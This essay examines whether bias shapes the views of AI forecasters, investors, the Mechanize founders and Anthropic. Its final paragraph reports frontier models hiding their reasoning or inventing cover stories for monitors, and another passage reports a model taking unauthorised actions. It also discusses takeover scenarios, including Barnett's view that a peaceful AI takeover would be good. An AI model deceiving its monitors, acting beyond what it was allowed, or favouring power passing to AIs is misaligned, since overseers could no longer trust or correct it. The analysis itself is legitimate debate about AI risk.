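If a single preference were producing every answer, people who worry about AI should agree with one another more than they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause in development. That is at least as alarming as anything in *The Problem* about timing. Yet Christiano has been more hopeful than MIRI about what would happen after a takeover. He argues that even a very slight preference for our survival could be enough for a powerful AI to spare us, because keeping humanity alive would take only a tiny share of its resources.

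*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* also shows some independence. Its author thinks reasonable people can disagree a lot about timelines, and would be "outright optimistic" on learning that AGI was 200 years away. The author's pessimism therefore depends on timelines, but only a large change would shift it, since the author would still consider AGI the largest single risk humanity faces if it were 50 years away.

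Violet Hour argued that because language models learn from human writing, future AIs will probably think in fairly human ways. Someone who expects AI to go badly agreed that AIs would have human-like concepts and learn in human-like ways, but offered an analogy to explain why they were still worried. If we bred octopuses to read and write until they were cleverer than us and helped to run important systems, they would be much more like us than wild octopuses are, and this person thought we should still be frightened. This reply could be sound, because an AI can share our concepts without sharing our values. But if a person concedes one point after another without becoming less worried, those points were probably not what made them worried.

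Christiano's mixed answers are good evidence that one preference has not shaped all of his views, but they don't show the same about someone else who gives the gloomy answer to every question.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

A biased person might revise a forecast only when the news is bad. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have a public record that can be checked for this pattern. Their group, the AI Futures Project, produced *AI 2027* and now regularly updates its forecasts of how soon AI will reach several milestones. One is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

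| Date | Change in the forecasts |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | Later than when *AI 2027* appeared. The median date for an automated coder was late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland |
| April 2026 | Sooner, with the medians moving to mid 2028 and mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner |
| November 2026 | Sooner, with all the authors expecting AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 |

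A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the April forecasts were between the original ones and those from late 2025, so the AI Futures Project had moved one way and then partly back. The group said it moved back because new models were better at coding than it had expected. It had also lowered its estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can handle, from about five and a half months to four or four and a half.

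*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had hardly changed their forecasts, but they had better evidence and were somewhat more confident in them.

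The November revision was much larger. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected the earliest date of anyone in the group, had given only a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they changed their minds because of an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. According to 凤凰网, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

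It is not suspicious that three of the four changes in the table brought the dates closer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least three of the four would go the same way about 63% of the time. People outside the group also reacted to METR's findings. Mowshowitz describes several who changed their forecasts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also describes many who remain sceptical.

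This record is a strong reply to the claim that these forecasters ignore inconvenient evidence about how soon AI will outperform people, but it has little bearing on their other answers. The group could grade *AI 2027* because it contained specific figures for how fast AI would improve. To test their views on alignment the same way, they would need to publish figures such as how often they expect the next generation of AIs to deceive their developers, and then report whether the actual rate was higher or lower.

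## Optimists whose answers suit their interests and tastes

MIRI's leaders may gain little from pessimism, but many optimists own shares in AI companies and could become very rich if development continues. They tend to hold four beliefs, all of which suit both investors and people who love technology but own no shares.

| Belief | How it suits someone with money in AI | How it suits someone who loves technology |
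|---|---|---|
| Alignment is tractable | Products can go on sale without a long delay | The most exciting machine ever built need not be a threat |
| Change will be gradual | Companies can fix problems as customers report them | AI takes its place beside electricity and the car |
| Regulation does harm | Start-ups avoid the cost of complying | Inventors stay free to build |
| Faster development is good | Profits arrive sooner | The wonders arrive within one's own lifetime |

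A critic can point out that these beliefs concern very different subjects. The difficulty of alignment depends on how AI systems work, the pace of change depends partly on how businesses adopt new tools, and whether regulation does harm depends on how governments behave. An investor who looked into each subject honestly would be lucky to reach the profitable answer every time.

The fourth belief adds little to this charge, because anyone who holds the other three and expects large benefits from AI will want it sooner. If the other three are independent and the evidence on each is balanced, one unbiased person in eight will hold all three. In the same invented example as before, 200 of 1,000 people are biased and 60% of those give every convenient answer, so 120 biased people and 100 unbiased people will hold all three beliefs. Someone who holds them is then 55% likely to be biased, compared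 with 91% for someone with six pessimistic answers.

But 20% is probably too low a starting figure for people with fortunes in AI. If half of them favoured the optimistic conclusion in advance, the result would be 83%. So the case against optimists depends more on how strong their motives are than on how many of their answers agree.

### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen created Mosaic, which Fortune (2023) calls the first widely used web browser, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs many AI start-ups. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) says AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created and calls developing it a moral obligation. He expects it to give every child a tireless tutor, speed up science, create jobs, raise wages and reduce deaths in war.

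On alignment, he argues that there is nothing to align, because AI is code that people own and control, has no goals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He expects AI to accelerate very quickly "if we let it", rather than gradually, which would also suit an investor.

Andreessen calls his AI tutor "infinitely compassionate", yet he treats AI as mere code when he turns to its dangers. The writer Alan Jacobs, in hostile annotations to the essay, calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could reply that he is only describing how the tutor will behave, and that a program can act patiently without feeling anything, but a program could also act dangerously without feeling anything. He judges AI's benefits by what it will do, but dismisses its dangers because it cannot want anything. This resembles the double standard for welcome and unwelcome claims that Dawson and her colleagues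 described.

Andreessen also accuses the other side of having convenient beliefs. He borrows an old economic idea about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because it shut down their legal competitors. He thinks the Baptists in the AI debate are people who sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who want rules that would keep out smaller rivals, and the researchers who are "paid to be doomers".

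By that standard, readers should also discount what an investor in AI start-ups says about the safety of AI. Andreessen concedes that impugning people's motives is not enough, and he also argues directly that nobody has said what would falsify the pessimists' theory. Barnett and his co-founders later made the same complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Andreessen then goes back to motives with two remarks that don't bear on whether AI is dangerous. He suggests that scientists who express guilt about their work may be boasting of its importance, and he says that California has always produced cults.

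His account of bootleggers makes the useful point that financial interests do not always point to the same answer about regulation. A large AI company might gain from expensive rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford, while a firm that owns shares in those competitors would lose. So a critic has to find out what an investor owns before calling the investor's view of regulation convenient. Andreessen's view matches his investments. In June 2023 he recorded an interview with his colleague Martin Casado, and a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) summarises his position as favouring open markets over regulation and considering fears of catastrophe misplaced. a16z re-released the interview in January 2026, but podcasts often rerun old episodes around the New Year, so this is only slight evidence that the firm's views have not changed.

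### Liking technology without owning any of it

Love of technology, or technophilia, can bias someone who has no money at stake. Through the affect heuristic, people who like a technology tend to judge it both useful and safe. The optimists' answers match this pattern much better than the pessimists' answers match the effect expected from disliking AI.

It is hard to tell how much each motive matters to Andreessen. The newsletter Disconnect notes that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and that Andreessen took up AI after the crypto boom collapsed. That looks like a financial motive, but people who love technology also move from one invention to the next. He wrote in praise of software long before the current boom, and the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* lists *Why Software Is Eating the World* and *It's Time to Build*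 among his best-known essays.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a later manifesto in which Andreessen complains of a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He lists "existential risk" and "sustainability" among the campaign's names. Someone who only wanted to protect AI investments would have little reason to attack sustainability, so love of technology explains this passage better than financial interest does.

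If a person is optimistic because they own shares in AI companies, selling the shares should make them less optimistic. They might also welcome regulation that hurts their competitors. A person who is optimistic because they love technology would stay optimistic after selling and would dislike the regulation whoever it hurt.

Academics are the most likely to have the second motive without the first. A professor who has spent thirty years on machine learning may own no AI shares and still find it painful to think that the field's greatest success could kill everyone. Believing that AI is safe spares the professor a hard choice about whether to continue the work, which is the second kind of convenience Worsnip described.

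Assuming this of every academic who gives an optimistic answer would be unfair. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. But he made his name partly by debunking AI products that do not work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also says his view holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI starting to rapidly improve itself. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously. If he has a bias, it is more likely to come from having a well-known theory to defend than from a love of gadgets.

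Technophilia is harder to test for than greed, because most technophiles have loved technology since childhood, so there is no earlier opinion to compare with their current one. Another test is to ask what they think of other technologies. Someone who has studied nuclear power, AI and the engineering of dangerous viruses, and considers all three perfectly safe, is probably relying on a general liking for technology. A person who is relaxed about AI but alarmed by the viruses is more likely to have considered each one separately. Many pessimists pass a similar test, since they are enthusiastic about most technology except AI.

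Another motive is the hope of living longer. Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded the research institute Epoch AI, has said that he selfishly wants his friends and family to benefit from AI, and that it could matter a great deal to his older relatives whether explosive growth comes in ten years or twenty. This is a good reason to want AI soon, but not evidence that AI is safe. Pessimists also have elderly relatives, so the same hope should tempt both sides towards optimism.

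### The dispute over Mechanize

Critics who suspect an optimist's motives usually cannot tell whether the belief or the interest came first. They have more evidence than usual about Mechanize, because its founders argued about AI risk in public for years before starting the company.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize in April 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AIs learn to do jobs. In its launch announcement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company said that American workers together earn about $18 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large". The founders wanted to automate the whole economy "as soon as possible".

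They soon had a lot at stake. Dina (2026) reports in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that investors valued Mechanize at $500 million early in 2026, and that by August Google was discussing a deal worth over $1.5 billion to hire some of its staff and license its technology. According to Sina's Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), Google completed a deal by September, and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers moved to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

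In 2025, Mechanize published an essay arguing that the full automation of work is inevitable. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, called it an example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and their minds supply justifications that make them the heroes. He guessed that people who stake their careers, fortunes and status on automation will work hard not to notice that humanity has a choice.

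Kulveit also objected to the essay's argument, saying it ignored the possibility that civilisation could become better at making collective decisions. Another critic pointed out that the world has fewer nuclear weapons than at the peak of the Cold War, which suggests that countries can sometimes hold back from a powerful technology. These would be good objections even if Mechanize were a charity. Kulveit's claim about the founders' motives was a guess, and it only gives readers a reason to check the essay carefully.

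A commenter replied that the founders seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company, so a wish to defend it could not explain those views. Barnett has made the same argument elsewhere, pointing to hundreds of comments, posts and arguments since at least 2023 in which he was sceptical about AI risk and proposals to pause AI. He says he had no plans for an AI company until shortly before Mechanize began.

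If these dates are right, the prospect of getting rich from Mechanize did not make Barnett doubt that AI is dangerous. He could still have had an earlier motive, such as a liking for technology or a dislike of the people who warn about it. One listener said the end of a long podcast with Barnett and Erdil came close to openly mocking the AI safety community. The dates also do not show that the founders would still be willing to change their minds. As with Yudkowsky's salary, money that arrives after a belief can make it harder to give up.

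Kulveit then cited a 2023 comment in which Barnett described AIs gradually taking over work until people handed them power. The AIs' values would slowly drift until the AIs stopped following human wishes, leaving people powerless or extinct. Barnett had called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", and said he was not sure what to do about it. Kulveit thought Barnett had since moved from seeing such an outcome as a disaster to seeing it as inevitable and good.

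This was a better argument than the original accusation because it identified a specific belief that seemed to have changed in a convenient direction at a convenient time. But people can change their minds for good reasons, and Barnett had two more years of evidence about AI.

Barnett answered that his views had changed less than Kulveit thought. He distinguished violent takeovers, which he considers wrong, from peaceful ones, in which people willingly transfer power to AIs through law and trade. He said he had chosen his words poorly in the comment Kulveit found, and quoted another of his comments from 2023, in which he said a peaceful AI takeover would be good.

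The second comment shows that Barnett did not invent the distinction to defend Mechanize, but the distinction only partly fits the first comment. In the scenario he called very bad, people had also handed over power willingly, so his objection must have been to what the AIs did afterwards. The distinction also does not answer all of Kulveit's criticism. In 2023, Barnett thought people might avoid the bad outcome by using AI to foresee it and asking AI how to prevent it, and this was his main reason for putting its probability no higher than 50%. Kulveit complained that this argument was missing from the 2025 essay, which called automation inevitable. In his reply, Barnett explained which outcomes he would welcome but did not address the omission.

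The record shows that Barnett did not change his values to suit his company, at least on the main point. It is still unclear how he came to think that automation was inevitable, which is an especially comfortable belief for someone trying to bring it about.

Barnett has also argued that a selfish person in his position would have behaved differently. He could have kept quiet about AI risk, or started a company that did the same work under a safety label, and he would make more money by building Mechanize than by writing essays. A commenter replied that this only shows he is not lying, because people who deceive themselves often make considerable sacrifices to keep thinking well of themselves.

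### What the critics have at stake

Kulveit has interests too, since he helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns that people could lose control of the world step by step as AI replaces them in the economy. If Barnett is right that a peaceful transfer of power would be good, Kulveit's best-known warning is about something people should welcome, which would be embarrassing for him. One could therefore call his attack on Mechanize a smart justification for his own career, and that would be about as well supported as his description of Mechanize.

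Both sides get paid, as MIRI's salaries show, but the amounts differ enormously. A participant in the discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* thought that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded, and no AI safety nonprofit can offer that. But larger sums do not necessarily cause proportionately more bias. A person who would lose their only income may find it harder to change their mind than a person choosing between being rich and very rich. Someone in the same discussion also pointed out that Mechanize's founders could use their technical skills to work on AI safety.

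### When belief leads to the investment

People who think AI is safe and valuable are more likely to invest in it or work on it. This would make optimism common among investors even if money never influenced anyone's opinion.

Suppose 1,600 people form their views before any of them has a stake in AI, and 200 of them hold all three of the optimistic beliefs. Half of these 200 go into the AI business, as do 5% of the other 1,400. Optimists then make up 59% of the business (100 of 170 people), compared with 12.5% of the original group, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

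Now suppose that working in AI leads half of the 70 others to talk themselves into optimism. The share of optimists rises to 79%. An outsider who sees that figure cannot tell that about three-quarters of the optimists were optimistic before they took the job and the rest became so because of it. That would require knowing what people thought before they joined, which is why Barnett's old comments matter so much.

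Mowshowitz thinks that many of the founders' beliefs are badly wrong, but he agrees that starting Mechanize followed from them. They thought that artificial general intelligence was a long way off, that its problems would be easy to solve and that hurrying would not make them harder. They also did not mind outcomes that he would mind very much, so he says the decision to start the company was "highly overdetermined". This makes it less likely that they worked backwards from the business to their beliefs, but it also means that several of their beliefs, on rather different subjects, favoured starting it.

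Self-selection can also cause mistakes when no one is biased. Barnett himself notes that the people who push hardest for faster AI are likely to be those who worry about it least, and that this can produce the unilateralist's curse. If many people could each take a risky action alone, the one who does will usually be whoever most underestimates the risk.

For example, suppose the true risk is 10% and 100 people estimate it honestly, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 2.5%. If only the person with that estimate starts a company, the founder will underestimate the risk by a factor of four despite being sincere and unbiased. Founders should allow for this by asking how many equally capable people considered the same step and decided against it. Barnett adds that the curse can also work the other way, if the most worried people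 can slow everyone else down.

### Erdil's forecast

An optimist accused of suspicious convergence can point to a belief that is bad for business. Erdil's forecast for full automation is a good candidate. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records a conversation on 27 November 2026 between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date was 2040, meaning he thought full automation was as likely to come after that year as before it. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

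Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly using only existing computers. Erdil thought there was a 10–20% chance of this within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

A founder who predicts a distant date for full automation will find it harder to raise money. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay about $57 today for $100 that will arrive in four years, but only about $14 for $100 that will arrive in fourteen. A founder who expects full automation in 2040 instead of 2030 therefore makes the payoff worth about three-quarters less to investors.

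However, Mechanize could earn money before full automation, since AI companies would pay for its training environments straight away. The founders' reasons for expecting slow progress also helped to sell the product. Their announcement said that AI models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans, and that Mechanize would supply the data needed to fix this. If AI could soon overcome these weaknesses by improving itself, there would be less need for the company. Long timelines also make it easier to defend speeding up automation. Mowshowitz points out that doing so could make sense if superintelligence is far away, but leaves people less time to prepare if superintelligence is close.

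A better reason to trust the forecast is that Erdil made a similar one before he had a company. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a debate with Barnett from their time at the institute, Erdil expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to transform the economy, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15. They then founded a company together. Dwarkesh Patel, one of their investors, now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). All three own part of the same company, but they have not arrived at the same timelines.

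Erdil also seems to have brought his forecasts forward as AI improved. When Patel interviewed him and Besiroglu in April 2025, they thought artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. The forecasts concern slightly different milestones, so they are not strictly comparable.

Erdil made other admissions in the 2026 debate that do not obviously help an AI company. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AIs more competent than any human expert. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge, and that civilisation needs a sensible plan in either case. Erdil accepted much of the other side's case but still thought it was too early to pause AI development, which is the conclusion his employer would prefer.

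### Whether the optimists' answers come apart

How soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to align are logically separate questions. More time gives researchers a better chance of solving a hard problem, but it does not make the problem easy, and they might waste the time. Barnett and Erdil disagreed by about twenty years on when powerful AI would arrive, yet agreed that the usual arguments for catastrophe are weak. Their low estimates of the risk therefore cannot both depend on long timelines. If a shared motive has biased them, the bias should appear in the answers they share, about alignment and the value of a pause.

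Optimists also disagree about what AI will do to work. Andreessen expects it to create jobs and raise wages, whereas Mechanize's founders set out to automate every job. At least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong, yet both sides conclude that people should build AI quickly. Someone who switched between the forecasts depending on the audience would be suspect, but when different people hold them, it mainly shows that people can want faster development while expecting different futures.

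Some answers look independent only because of how the six questions are arranged. In the table of uniformly optimistic answers, the answer on coordination is that governments and companies agree on rules and keep to them. But Andreessen expects large companies to capture the rules for their own benefit, and Mechanize's essay said that nobody can stop automation. Both answers are pessimistic about coordination, so neither set of answers is uniformly optimistic. Yet both are convenient, because someone who wants to build AI quickly would like to believe that attempts to restrain it are harmful or useless. An answer that weakens the case for building AI, such as Erdil's 20%, would count in an optimist's favour.

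The optimists' four beliefs also fit together less easily than they first appear to. If AI will be safe because change is gradual, then speeding it up reduces that safety, and an optimist should be able to say how much faster development could go before it became dangerous. Optimists who expect people to make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe should remember that regulators did part of that work. An optimist could answer both points, for example by arguing that the safety margin is very large or that regulators understand planes much better than they understand AI. But an optimist who has never considered them may have accepted each belief because it was welcome, without checking it against the others.

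## Companies that say building AI is the way to make it safe

Andreessen thinks AI is harmless and wants companies to build it quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks AI could be catastrophic but builds it anyway, arguing that a careful company can make it safer. Building AI is therefore supposed to serve both profit and safety, much as Oliver's opera was supposed to serve both the arts and human welfare. A reader of Lewis's essay proposed adding a similar claim to its list of suspicious examples, that building enormous language models is a good way to make AI more capable and also the best thing for AI safety.

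### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins by claiming that powerful AI may arrive within a decade, because models have improved predictably as developers used more computing power. It also claims that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI so that it reliably behaves well.

Anthropic then argues that researchers learn most about safety by experimenting on real AI systems, and that they need frontier models, the most capable ones available. Large models sometimes behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from small ones, and the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of principles. Anthropic also expects that if future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence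 of this will have to come from large models. In a footnote, it adds that using another company's model over the internet is not enough, because safety researchers need to retrain models and study their inner workings.

*Core views on AI safety* does not say who should pay for this. Its argument supports running a business only with the added premise that frontier models are too expensive to develop without revenue from customers.

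The last step in the argument is that careful developers should be at or near the front. In 2023, Anthropic worried that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more ambitious claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy its safety practices. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

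| Step | Does it suit an AI company? | What separate evidence would support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI may come soon | Yes, it attracts investors | Measured progress, and forecasts by people with no stake |
| Nobody knows how to make it reliably safe | Not obviously, since customers want safe products | Tests of current models, and the views of outside researchers |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Yes | A comparison of what researchers have learned from large and small models |
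| Safety researchers must build those models themselves | Yes | Proof that outsiders cannot get good enough access |
| Building them takes revenue | Yes | Proof that governments or donors would not pay |
| Careful developers should be at the front | Yes, very much | Proof that the company is more careful than its rivals, and that its influence on them outweighs the extra speed |

A step in the argument can suit the company and still be true. Whether experiments on large models are needed, for example, is mainly a question about how AI works, which a professor with no shares in the company could study. The later steps depend much more on how the company judges itself and its rivals.

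Amodei's proposals weaken the claim that safety researchers must build the models themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators and called on governments to make other companies do the same. If outsiders can study frontier models this way, safety research still needs someone to build the models, but the builders don't have to be the people who care most about safety. Anthropic could reply that a less careful company might not let the evaluators in.

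A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the last step with rough numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by stopping alone. The reasoning is sound but depends entirely on the gap between 80% and 60%, and every company would like to think it is the careful one. If three companies each put their own chance at 80% and the other two companies' at 60%, all three will race, and at least two of them are wrong about themselves.

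Anthropic also thinks it has a useful role however hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the company would help people enjoy AI's benefits sooner. If it is hard but possible, the company would look for solutions, and if it is practically impossible, it would gather the evidence and warn people. All three cases justify Anthropic's existence, which looks like suspicious convergence, but they do not all justify the same behaviour, because Anthropic accepts that nobody should develop very advanced AI if alignment is impossible. It also warns that such a world might look safe until very powerful AI already exists, so a company with customers to please could easily miss the signs.

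A company can guard against this by deciding in advance when to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic once pledged to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold and the company could not be sure the AI would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and an executive explained that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up a rule meant to restrain it because it believed that careful developers belong at the front.

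### Good for both, or best for both

Lewis's distinction between weak and strong convergence helps here. Building frontier models is quite plausibly good for both profit and safety. A model that does what people intend is safer and easier to sell, and Anthropic acknowledges that training models on human feedback, one of its main alignment methods, generates economic value.

It is much less plausible that one strategy is best for both profit and safety. An AI company could stay a year behind its rivals, build large models without selling them, or give up building them and campaign for regulation. With ten such strategies, the correlation between profit and safety would have to be 0.78, Gwern's figure, for there to be an even chance that the same one is best for both. Amodei says commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom", which suggests the correlation is lower.

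Amodei usually makes the weaker claim that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. With only two options, it is not very surprising for the same one to be better on both counts. But the comparison leaves out a third option, in which Anthropic exists but stays behind the leaders. In a footnote, Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. To justify leading, he needs to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed. The story about recruits is some evidence of influence, but it does not help measure how much leading speeds up the field.

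These admissions make his position more believable. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. If one strategy were best for both its business and its mission, Anthropic would never have had to make these sacrifices.

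### Researchers who like machine learning

Michael Dickens, who is pessimistic about AI companies' plans for alignment, makes a similar charge against safety researchers. Many of them trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. Some of this research also makes AI more capable. A pause in AI development could stop the work they enjoy, so Dickens wonders whether those who oppose a pause have ethical reasons or are protecting their careers.

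A Google DeepMind employee replied that many colleagues entered the field because arguments about extinction convinced them, and that people who just wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find it in many other places. This is a good answer to the suspicion that these colleagues don't care about safety, but it doesn't explain why they chose machine learning over, say, campaigning for a treaty.

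It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that machine learning is the best safety work for a particular person. Someone with ten years' experience in machine learning and none in diplomacy may well do more good in a laboratory than at a treaty negotiation, even if machine learning isn't the best safety work overall. A researcher who recognises this can stay in the laboratory and still support a pause.

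Dickens also lists his own possible biases, including his belief that future people matter as much as those alive today, which could lead him to put too much weight on preventing extinction.

### Warnings as marketing

Other critics accuse the same companies of exaggerating the danger. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that Anthropic already has a marketing department called "existential risk". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this accusation:

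- Warnings are hype, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help with your business.
- Warnings distract people from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use.
- Warnings encourage governments to trust only a few large companies with AI and ban everyone else.

Alexander thinks all three are clearly false. He points out that researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Others gave up a lot of money to speak out. Kokotajlo, for example, risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it.

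He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. By 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was worried about an arms race and wanted AI companies to cooperate. Like Barnett's old comments, these dates rule out the simplest accusation, that Amodei invented the danger to promote his company. They are less useful for judging his more convenient belief, that starting a leading AI company was the right response.

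The hype version also explains some warnings better than others. A company advertising its AI's power might boast that the AI could design a weapon. It would have less reason to admit that the AI disobeys instructions, since few customers want an assistant like that. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed unauthorised actions by one of its models and paused some training for several weeks.

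The accusation about regulation is harder to dismiss. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in the company's way. For example, Amodei wants governments to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that, unlike bank supervisors, they aren't backed by government penalties.

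But a sincere company would also adopt the practices it thought important and then recommend them to everyone, so the overlap is weak evidence of a plot. Support from Anthropic for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be more revealing. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance. Such a limit would most hurt the company closest to building that kind of AI, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than any federal one, whereas a company trying to write its own rules would probably prefer a single set.

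### When any statement confirms the charge

Critics accuse Anthropic of being both too alarming and too reassuring. They call it advertising when Amodei says AI could be catastrophic, and a defense of his business when he says careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the second claim more than he argues for it. If Amodei said nothing about the risks, people could accuse him of hiding them.

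Karpf notes that people who think Amodei is one of the good guys will see his September essay as responsible leadership, while people who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterdom. If so, the essay gives neither group much reason to change its mind.

Probability theory rules out becoming more suspicious of a company whatever it says. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company speaks mainly out of self-interest, and expects its next statement to be equally likely to alarm or to reassure. If an alarming statement would raise her suspicion to 60%, a reassuring one has to lower it to 40%, because the two must average to the 50% she started with. If she would become more suspicious either way, she should already have been more suspicious before the company spoke.

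This does not refute either accusation, since different people usually make them. A critic who expects self-interest to produce alarm can be consistent, and so can one who expects it to produce reassurance. But someone who switches between the two depending on what the company has just said has no evidence of bias.

The accusations can also be combined into a better one. A company with a reputation for safety benefits most if people think AI is dangerous enough to need careful developers, but not so dangerous that they should stop. According to the commenter who gave the 80% and 60% figures, Amodei usually puts the chance of catastrophe at around 15–25%, which suits Anthropic well. Anthropic's research strategy could encourage this belief, because the company says its work is most likely to matter if alignment is hard but possible. That is a good reason to prepare for such a world but no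 reason to think it likely, and people who prepare for it every day may forget this.

Unlike the other two, this accusation implies a risky prediction. It would look wrong if Anthropic announced that alignment was easy enough for any company to manage, or so hard that everyone, including Anthropic, should stop building AI. It also implies that the company will avoid safety measures that would seriously harm its interests.

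### What the companies' own employees said in 2026

A statement is better evidence of sincerity if it goes against the speaker's interests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

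At least some of the signers gave up fairly little by signing. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and that it contains no request to slow down now. If governments later slowed every company equally, the leaders would keep their lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". The signatures from Meta and Google employees may be more telling, since Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Employees of competing companies would also be unlikely to support the same statement if they thought it was a scheme to help one of the companies.

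A company can sincerely ask for a general slowdown while continuing to race. In *Import AI 467*, Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, calls the situation a collective action problem. A fisherman may sincerely want a limit on everyone's catch and still fish as much as he can until there is one, because his restraint alone would not save the fish. But a fisherman who cared only about money could also call for a limit, knowing that he would lose nothing until the others agreed. The statement is therefore weak evidence that a company is sincere.

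*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provides stronger evidence. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that many employees no longer think the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Employees, including researchers, also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

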